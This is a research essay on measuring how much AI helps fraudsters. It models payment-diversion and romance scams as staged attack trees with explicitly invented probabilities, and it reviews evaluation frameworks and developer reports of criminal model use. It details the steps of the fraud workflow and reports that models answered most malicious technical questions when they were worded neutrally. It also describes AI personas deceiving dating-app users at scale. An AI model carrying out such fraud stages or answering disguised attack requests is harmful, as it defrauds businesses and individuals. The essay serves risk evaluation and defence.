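Ashraf presents *decision compression* as his main contribution. The term means reducing the time and the independent channels a victim has for confirming who is making a request. In his example, from Hong Kong in January 2024, a finance employee joined a video conference with what looked like several colleagues and transferred about HK$200 million (US$25 million). Ashraf argues that breaking off the call to verify everyone's identity would have seemed unprofessional.

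Ashraf predicts that frauds with two or more channel switches leave victims less time to decide. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far. He offers a scheme for coding incidents that could test the prediction, but has coded only the Hong Kong case, and he gives its decision window as "same-day" in one place and 30 minutes in another. The Singapore case does not match the prediction, since it had two switches and the payment came two days after the first contact. One case can't refute a correlation, but this one suggests that hurrying the victim is only one way to prevent a check, and the non-disclosure agreement may have been another.

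Ashraf defines these attacks as ones that use generative AI, which is a bigger difficulty for measuring uplift. Results for attackers with and without the AI system are comparable only if both groups go through the same stages. An evaluator would need to reword "identity synthesis" as something like "prepare a false identity", which a person can do with a stolen photograph and a convincing manner on the phone.

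| Model | What defines a stage | Loops | Reconnaissance | Pretext | Channel switching | Payment diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill chain of Hutchins and colleagues | What an intruder must do to control a computer | No; a new attempt starts a new chain | Stage 1 | No stage | Missing | At best, actions on objectives |
| ATT&CK from MITRE | The attacker's reason for acting | No set order | Own tactic | Impersonation, under Stealth | A detail of Social Engineering | Financial Theft, under Impact |
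| Five phases of FS-ISAC | Progress towards the money | No, though investigators may start anywhere | Phase 1, with setting up infrastructure | Impersonation, under initial access | Missing | Execution, then monetization |
| F3, as Bergeron and colleagues define it | The fraudster's reason for acting | No set order | Own tactic | Mostly Resource Development | No tactic | Execution, then Monetization |
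| Six stages of Mai and colleagues | What a criminal might ask about | Only as learning, within evasion | Stage 2 | Falsification | Missing; scaling uses several channels for reach | Part of engagement and execution |
| Eight stages of Ashraf | A function in deceiving the victim | Yes, within stages and across campaigns | Stage 1 | Stages 2 and 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 7 |
| Six tactics of Lee and colleagues | The purpose of an utterance | Any order | Missing; "information gathering" means questioning the victim | Trust building | Missing | Financial exploitation |

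### Stages and properties

The AI Security Institute includes scaling in its list, but a fraudster with one target can steal the money without it. Scaling changes how many times the campaign runs and how much each run costs. A single score for scaling would also hide any bottleneck, such as the limit on conversations in the earlier arithmetic. It is better to record how many targets the attacker can handle at each stage, and at what cost.

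Evasion also runs through the whole campaign, and the lists define it differently. Mai and colleagues use the word for adapting to alerts and past failures, while Lee and colleagues use it for isolating a victim from family, bank or police. Bergeron and colleagues give phone-number spoofing as an example, and list techniques from other tactics a second time under Defense Evasion if they also help the fraudster avoid detection. In the part of ATT&CK about organisations' networks, MITRE split that tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment (*Updates*, April 2026), in the same month that F3 came out with the old name.

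Treating evasion as a separate stage can also make the arithmetic wrong. Suppose 60% of first messages get past a company's email filter and 5% of the people who receive one reply. The reply rate per message sent is then 3%. An evaluator who measures that 3% and then multiplies it by 60% for "evasion" gets 1.8%, which counts the filter twice. Getting past the filter should be part of the test of success for first contact, and getting past the bank's monitoring should be part of the test for moving the money. A deliberate act against one particular control, such as switching off an alert, can be a separate stage because someone can check whether it worked.

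Decision compression and trigger activation describe how a fraudster conducts the conversation. Ashraf's descriptions of the two overlap, since both include urgency and secrecy, so an evaluator could not tell which stage an urgent, secret request had passed. For both stages, an evaluator can instead record whether the victim checks the request through an independent channel and what comes of it, as Ashraf's coding scheme does. In *Mobius Group v Inoteq*, the customer tried to check, but the attempt failed because of a bad phone line.

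There is a stronger case for treating channel switching as a stage, because the finance director could have declined to join the Zoom meeting, and appearing live as a chief executive takes different tools from typing messages as a finance chief. But the police account of the US$6.6 million supplier fraud mentions only email, so a switch isn't required in every campaign and belongs on only some branches of the tree. Pretexting needs to be split in two. Preparing the false identity and its documents comes before contact and produces something the fraudster can use, while keeping the story consistent afterwards is part of the conversation.

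### Four tests for a boundary

A stage should end in a result that two people would record in the same way. They would agree more easily on whether the victim sent the payment than on whether the victim trusted the caller. When Lee and colleagues had two people label a sample of utterances by tactic, their agreement was 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though the categories were fairly broad. Bergeron and colleagues go further and require that the bank be able to see a technique's effects. That suits a bank's catalogue but is too strict for a laboratory, where an evaluator can read the research a model has done on a target even though no bank would see it.

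The next test is whether the stage requires a skill or resource that adjacent stages don't. Ashraf's reconnaissance and persona reconstruction both consist largely of collecting and digesting material about people. A model that does well at one will probably do well at the other, so separate scores would add little. Moving stolen money is very different because it requires bank accounts, and often people willing to lend theirs, no matter how well the fraudster writes.

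Steps can also be separated because different defences act on them. Hutchins and colleagues match each stage of the kill chain with the measures that could detect or block it, and illustrate the benefit with three attempts by the same intruder. In December the defenders block the delivery and discover a previously unknown exploit. In March the intruder gets past the earlier defences with a new delivery method, but reuses the exploit and fails again. Defenders who had recorded only "attack blocked" in December would not have known what to prepare for. In payment diversion, an email filter, a call-back to the supplier and a freeze on the receiving account act at different points. If two neighbouring steps face the same defence, their chances of success are probably correlated, and multiplying them as if they were independent will give a misleading estimate.

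Finally, a stage should produce something the next one can start from. Reconnaissance produces a file on the target. An evaluator can give the same file to every person or model being tested on writing first messages, so that differences in research do not affect the scores. A half-finished conversation is harder to hand over, because part of the output is the victim's state of mind, such as the trust the false lawyer had built before the video meeting.

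These four tests can conflict. First contact and the conversation that follows use much the same writing skill, but they should stay separate because they have different results and either can be the bottleneck. Planning produces something to hand on, but no defence acts on the plan itself and much of it amounts to choosing a branch of the tree, so planning can be grouped with reconnaissance. Only the observable result is essential, since a stage without one cannot have a success rate. The other three tests are reasons to divide a stage further or leave it whole.

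For payment diversion this gives about six stages: researching the target, preparing the pretext, getting a response, keeping up the conversation until the victim agrees to pay, getting the payment past any checks, and moving the money out of reach. Any change of channel counts as part of the conversation stage.

Real campaigns also return to earlier stages. The Singapore fraudsters, for example, went back to the conversation to ask for a second payment. An attack tree cannot contain a loop, so an analyst has to draw the second demand as another branch or treat it as a new campaign against someone who has already paid.

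The number of stages a fraud is divided into should not change its estimated chance of success, but it easily can. If an evaluator assumes a 90% chance of success at every stage, the overall chance is 59% with five stages and 48% with seven. Evaluators can avoid this by measuring each stage's success rate among the attempts that got through the previous stage.

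## An attack tree for payment-diversion fraud

To turn the six stages of payment diversion into an attack tree, an analyst has to give each one a test of success, a probability and a place under a gate. The root goal is "a company pays a genuine invoice into the wrong account and cannot recover the money", which is close to UK Finance's definition of an invoice scam. This goal excludes the Singapore deepfake case, because the finance director's company did not owe the money. CEO fraud of that kind needs its own tree, though the two trees would share several leaves.

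### The tree and its baseline numbers

The fraudster has to complete six steps in order, so they go under a sequential AND gate:

- A company pays a genuine invoice into the wrong account and cannot recover the money (sequential AND)
  - Research the target: 0.90
  - Prepare the pretext: 0.80
  - Make contact (OR): 0.325
    - From a compromised mailbox: 0.10
    - From a look-alike sender: 0.25
  - Get the new bank details confirmed over a channel the fraudster controls: 0.30
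  - Get the payment approved: 0.40
  - Move the money beyond recall: 0.60

All of these probabilities are invented to make the arithmetic concrete, because crime statistics don't record the separate steps of a fraud. Each probability is conditional on success at every earlier step.

Contact is an OR gate because either route will do. UK Finance describes the same pair of routes for CEO fraud, where the criminal either gets into the company's email system or uses software to imitate the sender. In an invoice fraud the mailbox would often be the supplier's. Both routes fail 0.90 × 0.75 = 67.5% of the time, so the chance of contact is 32.5%. The root is then

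0.90 × 0.80 × 0.325 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.0168,

or about 1.7%. Out of 1,000 companies that fraudsters set out to defraud, 234 respond to a message, 70 accept the new bank details, 28 pay, and 17 lose the money for good.

The OR gate overstates the fraudster's chances if the fraudster has no way into anybody's mailbox, or if one failed message puts the company on its guard. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation SaferAI, uses a CHOICE gate for such cases. Success at any one option is enough, but the attacker can try only one. *Attack Tree Generation via Process Mining* (2024) calls this exclusive choice and gives the example of an attacker with a single bomb, who can use it on the door or the window.

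The probability at the root is about 1.3% if the fraudster can try only the look-alike sender, which gives a 25% chance of contact, and 0.5% if the fraudster can try only the mailbox. The analyst therefore has to decide how the attacker chooses before calculating a value for a CHOICE gate. A fraudster who knows the odds would choose the look-alike sender. If one fraudster in five chose the mailbox anyway, the average probability at the root would be 1.1%.

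The difference between the two gates can itself be a form of uplift. If a new tool lets a fraudster try both routes instead of only one, the chance of success at the root rises by 30%, from 1.3% to 1.7%, even though neither route is more likely to work.

### Tests and defences at each leaf

| Leaf | Counts as a success when | What the fraudster needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | The file correctly names a supplier, an invoice the company expects to pay and the person who handles it | Planning |
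| Pretext | The false identity and documents contain nothing that contradicts the file | Language |
| Compromised mailbox | The person who handles the invoice responds to a message from the supplier's real account | Non-AI resources such as a stolen password, or hacking skill |
| Look-alike sender | The same person responds to a message from an imitation address | Language |
| Confirmation | The company accepts the new bank details without having reached the real supplier | Voice on the phone, language in writing |
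| Approval | The payment leaves for the new account | Planning, to fit the company's routine |
| Movement | The banks can no longer freeze or return the money | Non-AI resources, mainly bank accounts |

The test for confirmation is also met when the company never checks. If the test required the fraudster to answer a query, the tree would leave out the easiest frauds, where nobody asks. In the US$6.6 million supplier case, for example, the police mention no check before the payment.

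An evaluator can test research and pretext without deceiving anybody. For research, the evaluator writes a website, staff profiles and some press releases for a fictional company, has the model compile a file from them, and has two people mark the file against a checklist. For pretext, finance staff pick out the documents they would query from a mixture of genuine and false supplier documents. The defences at these two leaves are fairly weak. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* advises being careful about what one shares online. Nacha's *Business Email Compromise* (2019), from the body that writes the rules for American bank-to-bank payments, recommends keeping non-public business details off social media and registering domain names that resemble the company's own, which makes impersonation harder. But a company can't hide all its suppliers, and public bodies often have to publish theirs.

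The look-alike sender route should be tested with a mock inbox. Volunteers who have agreed to a study of office work handle a morning's messages, some of them false, on a system that sends nothing externally. The hard part of the compromised mailbox route is getting in, which a writing test would not measure. An evaluator can instead use a hacking test on an isolated mail server, or a success rate from security exercises that companies have authorised.

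Different defences work against the two routes. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide* suggests a banner on every email from outside the organisation. Nacha advises forwarding a payment request to an address typed in by hand instead of pressing "reply", so that the question goes to the real supplier. Neither helps if the fraudster has access to the supplier's mailbox, because the banner also appears on the supplier's genuine emails and the fraudster can read the forwarded question. Unique passwords and checks for unexpected mailbox rules protect a mailbox, but the company that stands to lose the money can't adopt them on the supplier's behalf.

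To test the confirmation step, volunteers can play the accounts staff of an invented company while a person or a model plays the supplier. The volunteers should know beforehand that the study may involve deception, and the researchers should explain everything to them afterwards. To test the approval step, researchers can use a copy of a payment system that handles no real money, provided that it follows a real company's rules.

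Guidance on approval centres on review by a second person. The FBI suggests that two people sign off on transfers. *Verify Before Trust*, written for finance staff by the Missouri education network MOREnet, recommends a second review before any payment or change of account, with a written record of each check. A second signature gives much less protection if both people look at the same supplier record after a colleague has already changed it. Another difficulty, according to UK Finance, is that businesses regularly make large genuine payments, so a fraudulent one does not stand out.

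Moving the money is the only leaf that a laboratory cannot test both safely and realistically, so the evaluator has to rely on records. The defence is for the receiving bank to freeze the account. Under the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, a team set up in 2018 sends the transaction details to a contact at that bank and requests the freeze.

This leaf also has the best outcome data. According to UK Finance, British businesses lost £28.0 million to invoice and mandate scams in 2025 and got £10.6 million back, so 62% was not recovered. Its closeness to the invented 60% is partly a coincidence, because the amount returned includes refunds from the victim's own bank, which cost the fraudster nothing. The FBI's 58% success rate in freezing money is no better a guide, because it covers only frauds that someone noticed in time.

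Attack countermeasure trees, which the survey by Kordy and colleagues credits to Roy, Kim and Trivedi, have separate events for detecting an attack and for mitigating it. The FBI's rate applies to mitigation. If victims noticed in time in half of all cases (another invented number), the freeze would stop 0.50 × 0.58 = 29% of thefts. The fraudster would then keep the money 71% of the time, and the probability at the root would rise to 2.0%.

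### The call back as a defence node

The most common defence in public guidance is to phone the supplier on a number already on file before accepting new bank details. Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* advises never using a phone number or email address from the message itself. A check made with those details would go to the fraudster, which is what "a channel the fraudster controls" means.

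In the tree, the call back is a defence node attached to confirmation. Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012), in *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees*, multiply the attack's chance of success by the chance that the defence fails. In their example, an attack from outside a network would succeed 40% of the time without a firewall, and the firewall stops it 40% of the time, so it succeeds 0.40 × 0.60 = 24% of the time. If the call back catches 90% of the frauds that would otherwise get past confirmation, the chance of success falls from 30% to 3% at that step and from 1.7% to about 0.17% at the root.

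Cutting the probability of any of the six steps tenfold would do the same, since the calculation multiplies them. A defence that acts on only one branch of the OR gate achieves less. If the banner on outside email halved the look-alike sender's chances, the root probability would fall only to 1.1%, because the fraudster could still use the mailbox.

Kordy and colleagues note that the calculation is valid only if the actions in the tree do not depend on one another. A call back probably breaks this condition, because staff are most likely to skip it when a request seems obviously genuine, as a well-made fraudulent request does. Suppose the call always exposes the fraud, and staff make it for 90% of all requests but for only 60% of the ones they find convincing. The probability of confirmation then falls to 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 and the probability at the root to 0.67%, four times the figure that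 assumes independence. The call-back rate therefore has to be measured among people who would otherwise have accepted the false details, rather than averaged over everyone who receives them.

A call to the supplier may not establish whether new bank details are genuine, as happened in *Mobius Group v Inoteq*, where the phone line was bad. An evaluator should therefore record both whether the call took place and whether it settled the question. The FBI also recommends verifying changes to a supplier's contact information, because calling the number on file gives no protection if the fraudster put it there. An analyst who thinks a fraudster is likely to change the number can add that step to the tree as an attack on the defence node.

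### How finely to divide a step

Any of these leaves could be split further. Confirmation, for instance, could become "the clerk asks a question" and "the answer satisfies the clerk". *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to SaferAI's cyber report, describes the trade-offs of splitting steps. Narrow steps are easier to estimate individually, match the narrow skills that benchmarks measure, and show which step a defender should work on. But an expert estimating a broad step can draw on a general sense of how often it works, including by routes nobody has listed. Splitting the step forces the analyst to list the routes, and some will be missing. Experts may also picture different scenarios when they estimate the narrow steps. If one imagines a phone call when estimating how often the clerk asks a question, and another imagines an email when estimating how often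 the answer satisfies the clerk, the product of their estimates doesn't describe any actual fraud.

Murray and colleagues start from the tactics in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and use four rules to decide whether to break a tactic down into techniques:

- Split it when AI capabilities need a different measurement for each technique.
- Add only techniques that are essential to the scenario.
- Leave it whole when nobody really knows how the attacker would proceed.
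- Leave it whole when it nearly always succeeds, since the extra detail would hardly change the result.

Contact should be split under the first rule, because getting into a mailbox and writing a plausible email are different skills. The same rule supports splitting confirmation into phone and email if the evaluator plans to test a voice model. Research should stay whole under the last rule, because even perfect research would raise the root only from 1.7% to 1.9%.

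That figure understates the value of research because a better file on the target also makes the later conversation more convincing. If it raised confirmation from 0.30 to 0.36, the root would reach 2.0%, a bigger gain than eliminating research failures would bring. Murray and colleagues sometimes deal with this by treating reconnaissance as certain to succeed. Outright failure then reduces the number of attempts counted, and the quality of the research affects the success rates of later steps. If an analyst did the same here for both research and pretext, the root would be 2.3%, but that rate would apply only to the 720 attempts that get as far as sending a message, not to all 1,000 that fraudsters begin. The expected number of thefts is 17 either way.

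The companion paper also advises analysts not to split a step when they have data on its outcome but not on how it comes about. This applies to moving the money, where British figures roughly describe the outcome but splitting the step into noticing and freezing required a made-up number. The paper says analysts should avoid steps whose outcome changes the path the attack takes afterwards.

The contact gate breaks this last rule. A message from the supplier's real account, perhaps in the middle of an existing exchange about the invoice, must be easier to believe than one from an imitation address. Suppose confirmation succeeds 52.5% of the time after a compromised mailbox and 20% of the time after a look-alike sender. If the fraudster tries the mailbox first and the look-alike sender only when that fails, confirmation still succeeds 30% of the time on average, and the root probability is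 still 1.7%. But for a fraudster who can use only one route, the root probability is now about 0.9% with either, down from 1.3% for the look-alike sender and up from 0.5% for the mailbox.

The order of the steps may also differ. In the invoice fraud that Murray and colleagues model, an amateur gets into the target's inbox and then alters a legitimate invoice found there, so part of the research comes after the break-in. An analyst who cares about these differences should draw the two routes as separate branches from contact onwards. This requires three more estimates, a second one each for confirmation, approval and movement.

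### SaferAI's objection to attack trees

Murray and colleagues considered building attack trees for their risk models but concluded that the trees were at the wrong level of abstraction for their purpose. Each tree would describe a break-in to one particular computer network, which would then have to represent all networks of its type. They argue that one network cannot show how the effect of AI varies across many, that there is little data about any specific set-up, and that experts may be unable to supply all the estimates needed. They add that modelling how so many quantities depend on one another risks overfitting, which means fitting the model to accidental details of its data.

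The models they built instead are closer to attack trees than this suggests. Each model is a set of ATT&CK tactics that either succeed or fail, and all of them must succeed. Some of the tactics are broken down further by AND, OR and CHOICE. Each model is therefore a shallow attack tree, and the companion paper even compares its way of dividing up an attack to fault tree analysis. Their objection is to the amount of detail in attack trees.

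The payment-diversion tree has only seven leaves, so the complaint about the number of estimates is a weak objection to it. The sequential gate also keeps the dependencies manageable, because each step needs only one success rate, conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. But the number of estimates grows quickly if the analyst wants to cover more than one kind of attempt. With two contact routes and three sizes of company, the six steps would need up to 36 estimates.

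The complaint about a single network partly applies to this tree. Most companies have some form of the office procedures it describes, such as receiving invoices, updating bank details and releasing payments. But in a very small firm, one person may do all three, and then the attacker has no separate approval to get past.

Averaging over different companies can also give the wrong answer. Suppose half of companies are careless and half are careful. At a careless company, confirmation succeeds 50% of the time and approval 70%. At a careful one, each succeeds 10% of the time. The averages are 30% and 40%, as in the baseline. But five out of six attempts that get past confirmation are at careless companies, so approval succeeds in 60% of those attempts, and the probability at the root is 2.5% instead of 1.7%. An evaluator who tests approval on a fresh sample of companies would measure 40% and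 therefore underestimate the root probability.

The lack of data is at least as serious for fraud as for hacking. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they had no suitable benchmark for social engineering and had to extrapolate from two tests of hacking skill. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), another SaferAI companion paper, describes the ideal as an evaluation of every step in conditions close to real use, but calls such test environments intractable. That seems too pessimistic for the middle steps of an invoice fraud, because an accounts office is much easier to imitate than a power company's network, but it's about right for the movement of money.

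### A romance scam

In a romance scam, the fraudster convinces the victim that they are in a relationship and then asks for money. The root becomes "a person sends money to a false partner and cannot recover it". Research and pretext are reduced to a false profile, which the fraudster may reuse for many targets. There is no invoice and usually no second person to approve the payment, though the victim's bank may question it. The whole relationship takes place over a channel the fraudster controls, so confirmation over such a channel is no longer a single event.

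The bigger change is that the conversation repeats for weeks. An attack tree cannot contain a loop, and its leaves, in the definition that Budde and Stoelinga use, are indivisible actions. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) also assumes that the attacker can attempt each basic step only once. (The paper mentions a possible extension in which the attacker tries steps one by one and decides how to spend the rest of the budget after seeing what worked.)

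An analyst can get around this by drawing each week as a separate step. Suppose that in any week 5% of the remaining targets send their first payment, 10% break off contact and 85% keep talking. After six weeks, 21% of targets have paid, and after twelve weeks, 29% have. The tree grows with each week added, and the analyst has to decide in advance how many weeks to include.

A simpler option is to replace this part of the tree with a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next step depends only on the present state. The states are "talking", "gone" and "has paid". If a target who is talking has a 0.05 chance of paying and a 0.10 chance of leaving at each step, the chance that they eventually pay is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10) = 33%, which the analyst can enter in the tree as a single leaf. The model assumes that these rates never change, but someone who has been talking for two months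 is presumably more attached than someone who began on Monday. Separate states for early and late conversation would help.

The loop also means that a large effect can be hard to detect in a short test. If an AI system halved the rate at which targets break off, from 10% to 5% a week, the share who eventually pay would rise from 33% to 50%. In a one-week test, the only visible change would be a rise from 90% to 95% in the share who had stayed or paid. The evaluator would need more than 400 targets in each group to detect that difference reliably.

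Victims can also pay more than once. UK Finance counted an average of 9.7 payments per romance scam in 2025, compared with 1.6 per invoice or mandate scam. If the chance of another payment were the same after each one, it would need to be about 90% to produce the romance scam average. Romance scam losses came to about £6,200 per case, or £640 per payment, so a leaf that records only whether the victim paid would miss most of the harm. It makes more sense to record the total sent by a fixed date.

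Banks returned 67% of romance-scam losses to victims, a much larger share than businesses got back from invoice scams. Using this figure for the last leaf would overstate how often romance fraudsters fail to keep the money, because it includes refunds from the victims' own banks. A victim who has made nine or ten payments over several weeks may also report the fraud too late to recover the early ones from the fraudster.

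## Choosing which stages to test

Testing all seven leaves of the payment-diversion tree thoroughly would cost more than most evaluators can spend. Suppose volunteers playing accounts staff accept false bank details 30% of the time when a person plays the supplier, and the evaluator wants to know whether an AI system raises this to 40%. The study needs about 360 volunteers in each group to meet the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). Testing one leaf with one model would therefore take more than 700 people, and developers release new models several times a year.

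It makes sense to find the campaign's bottlenecks first and spend most of the money on testing them. Tests of the research and pretext stages are much cheaper, but an evaluator who runs only those may learn little about the campaign.

### What makes a stage a bottleneck

A stage can limit a campaign because it costs a lot of money, takes a lot of working time, needs a skill the fraudster lacks, or is hard to repeat for many targets at once. The hardest stage by one of these measures may not be the hardest by another. A phone call in fluent German takes ten minutes, but a fraudster who speaks no German can't make it. Receiving a stolen payment may take little skill, but each payment needs a bank account that the bank may freeze as soon as a victim complains.

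Working time is the easiest of these to quantify. The next table shows 1,000 companies going through the tree, using the baseline probabilities from the previous section and invented working hours.

| Stage | Attempts that reach it | Hours per attempt | Total hours | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 54% |
| Pretext | 900 | 1 | 900 | 16% |
| Contact | 720 | ¼ | 180 | 3% |
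| Confirmation | 234 | 5 | 1,170 | 21% |
| Approval | 70 | 1 | 70 | 1% |
| Movement | 28 | 10 | 280 | 5% |

The group works 5,600 hours for 17 thefts, or about 330 hours per theft. If a model wrote the first messages with no human work, the group would save only 3% of this time.

However, more than two thirds of attempts that reach the contact stage fail there. If a model doubled the response rate, and the additional respondents were as easy to deceive as the others, the group would work 7,120 hours for 34 thefts, or about 210 hours each, a reduction of more than a third. So before ruling out a stage that takes up little of the group's time, the evaluator also has to consider how often attempts fail there and whether a better tool could change that.

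### Google DeepMind's framework

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, set out Google DeepMind's method for choosing tests of hacking ability. They argue that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is that it could drastically reduce the time, money or expertise needed for attack stages that used to require a lot of it. Just as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods, an evaluator can track the resources needed to carry out a basket of typical attacks.

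To fill the basket, they analysed over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, together with data on past intrusions. They favoured attacks that are common, do serious damage and seem likely to benefit from AI. This gave them seven types:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which means overwhelming a system with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
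- SQL injection, which abuses a website's database
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page
- zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws the software's maker doesn't know about

The second step is to find the bottlenecks. Rodriguez and colleagues drew up a first list from the incident records of Mandiant, Google's security firm, and then asked ten Google offensive security experts about 13 famous attacks, such as Stuxnet and WannaCry. For each phase of the kill chain, the experts estimated the direct expenses and the days of work that a Google security expert of median skill would need without AI tools. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

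Building the malicious program, or weaponization, took 36% of the resources on average and was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 cases. Reconnaissance took 19% and was a bottleneck in seven. Delivery took 8%. Some averages depend heavily on a single case. The final phase, actions on objectives, cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 without the SolarWinds espionage attack of 2020.

We can learn little about fraud from these numbers. None of the 13 attacks was a payment diversion, and a security expert at Google has little in common with a worker in a scam centre. The procedure is more useful, since an evaluator could ask fraud investigators for the same kind of estimates. The 10% threshold needs care, because whether a step reaches it depends on how finely the analyst divides the attack. In the table above, confirmation takes 21% of the hours and is clearly a bottleneck, but if the analyst split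 it into three equal steps of 7%, none of them would count as one.

In the third step, the evaluator designs tests for the bottlenecks. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest measuring how long the model takes compared with a person using other tools, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user needs, and how easily it can repeat the task for other targets. The fourth step combines the results into a "cost differential score", meant to express how much the model could change the cost of the attacks. The paper gives no formula for this score and no value for any model.

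The framework's treatment of phishing shows that it fits fraud poorly. The bottlenecks it lists are gathering information about the target, creating a malicious attachment or link, and sending it. These are the first steps of a break-in, and they leave out the conversation and payment stages of a fraud.

The tests are even further removed from fraud. Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 challenges from an unpublished collection owned by the company Pattern Labs, so that the challenges could not have been in the models' training data. In each one, the model has to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a flaw, avoiding detection or attacking a simulated network. The techniques listed under delivery are technical, such as cross-site scripting, and no technique on the whole list involves deceiving a person. Although the basket includes phishing, the tests did not measure whether a model could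 persuade anybody.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model they tested in early 2025, solved 11 of the 50: both warm-up tasks, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It often mistyped commands or kept trying small variations on an approach that had failed. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) concluded in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, a summary for general readers, that the models of the time were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough capabilities on their own.

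That conclusion is now out of date. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes the first zero-day exploit that Google's analysts believe criminals developed with AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview close to the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws. Gemini 2.0 Flash had succeeded in about 6% of the tests of that skill. An evaluator who dropped those tests in 2025 because of the low score would have missed a major change within little more than a year.

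### Whether criminals would use the tool

A high score may matter little if criminals have no use for the capability. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that evaluators should also consider whether criminals would adopt a tool. Adoption depends on whether the tool cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets, requires little skill, and gets past defences at least as well as their present methods. The harm depends on which criminals adopt it, whether it enables new kinds of attack, and whether it allows attacks by people who could not have carried them out before.

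Their case study concerns attackers who ask a chatbot for technical help in the middle of a job. They wrote 100 neutrally worded questions with checkable answers, plus a matching version of each that revealed the malicious purpose, and put them to three models:

| Model | Answered the neutral version | Answered the malicious version | Answered the neutral version correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99% | 68% | 52% |
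| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 64% | 55% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90% | 81% | 33% |

The same models answered only 8% to 34% of the requests in HarmBench, an older set with much blunter wording. An evaluation based on blunt requests would therefore have made the safeguards look far stronger than they were against polite requests.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, even though the models almost never refused and answered correctly about half the time. They reasoned that this sort of help speeds up known techniques a little, doesn't cut costs much, and is useful mainly to people who already know what to ask. The three models are now old, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda expected accuracy to rise. A more lasting weakness is that they recommend economic measurements but made none in the case study, so their view of what attackers would save is a judgement. They cite an estimate by the evaluation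 group METR that AI cost about a thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks that both could complete. If AI saved attackers that much at a real bottleneck, it would be hard to call the risk moderate.

They also doubt that writing emails is the main constraint on phishing. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the FBI saw no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group's count rose gradually until March 2023 and then fell suddenly, which the group attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away domain names. If losing free domain names reduced phishing that much, then getting domain names probably limited phishing more than writing emails did.

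This is reasonable evidence about the volume of phishing but weaker evidence about its success. Better emails could produce more theft from the same number of attacks, which a count of attacks would not show. The figures also stop in 2024 and mostly concern bulk phishing, where a campaign needs many web addresses, while a payment-diversion fraud may need only one.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge the objection that nobody can reliably predict what criminals will adopt, so evaluators should test widely to get an early warning. They answer that limited resources force a choice anyway. An evaluator can partly address both concerns by running cheap tests on every stage and reserving large studies with volunteers for the likely bottlenecks.

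### Where developers have recorded AI use

Since Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote, AI developers have published many more cases of criminals using their models, covering most stages of a fraud. For the research stage, the May report from Google Threat Intelligence Group describes attackers asking for charts of who reports to whom in large organisations, especially in finance, security and human resources. The attackers could then tailor phishing messages to the people with the right access. Of the recorded uses, this is the closest to payment diversion, since most of the fraud cases are scams on individuals.

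Several of those were run from Cambodia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that used ChatGPT to prepare its pretexts, including images of forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations. OpenAI's earlier report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes a group, which the company calls "False Witness", that posed as law firms able to recover money that victims had already lost to fraud. The group made fake bar association cards and confidentiality agreements intended to stop victims seeking outside help, much like the agreement in the Singapore deepfake case. It most often used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from its targets.

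For first contact, the same report describes "Date Bait", a scam on Indonesian men in which the operators wrote advertisements for a fake dating service and used a chatbot as its receptionist. Claims Journal's *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (2026) covers a lawsuit in which Google alleges something similar about a suspected Chinese group. Date Bait's staff then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the men for larger and larger payments. They also used it to produce daily reports, which included the staff's estimates of how much more each victim could be made to pay.

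The largest recorded use of AI is in conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio with more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 personas run by Claude talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages, while the studio advertised the service as fully human. Users paid for the messages with coins bought in the app.

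None of these fraud cases involved using AI to move stolen money between accounts. That fits the view that this stage depends mainly on resources other than AI, but it could also mean that the models refused, or that the fraudsters did not need help or used a tool nobody was monitoring. Guru and colleagues found that hackers also used AI mostly in the early stages. Of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned, 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Between the first and second halves of their year of data, phishing fell by 8.6% while some activities inside networks increased.

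Developers can see only what passes through their own services. The dating studio used Claude for its automated personas, a second company's model to suggest replies for its human workers to send, and a third model for images, so no developer saw the whole operation. If a fraudster runs a downloaded model, its developer sees nothing. The published cases were also selected. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical, and Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify.

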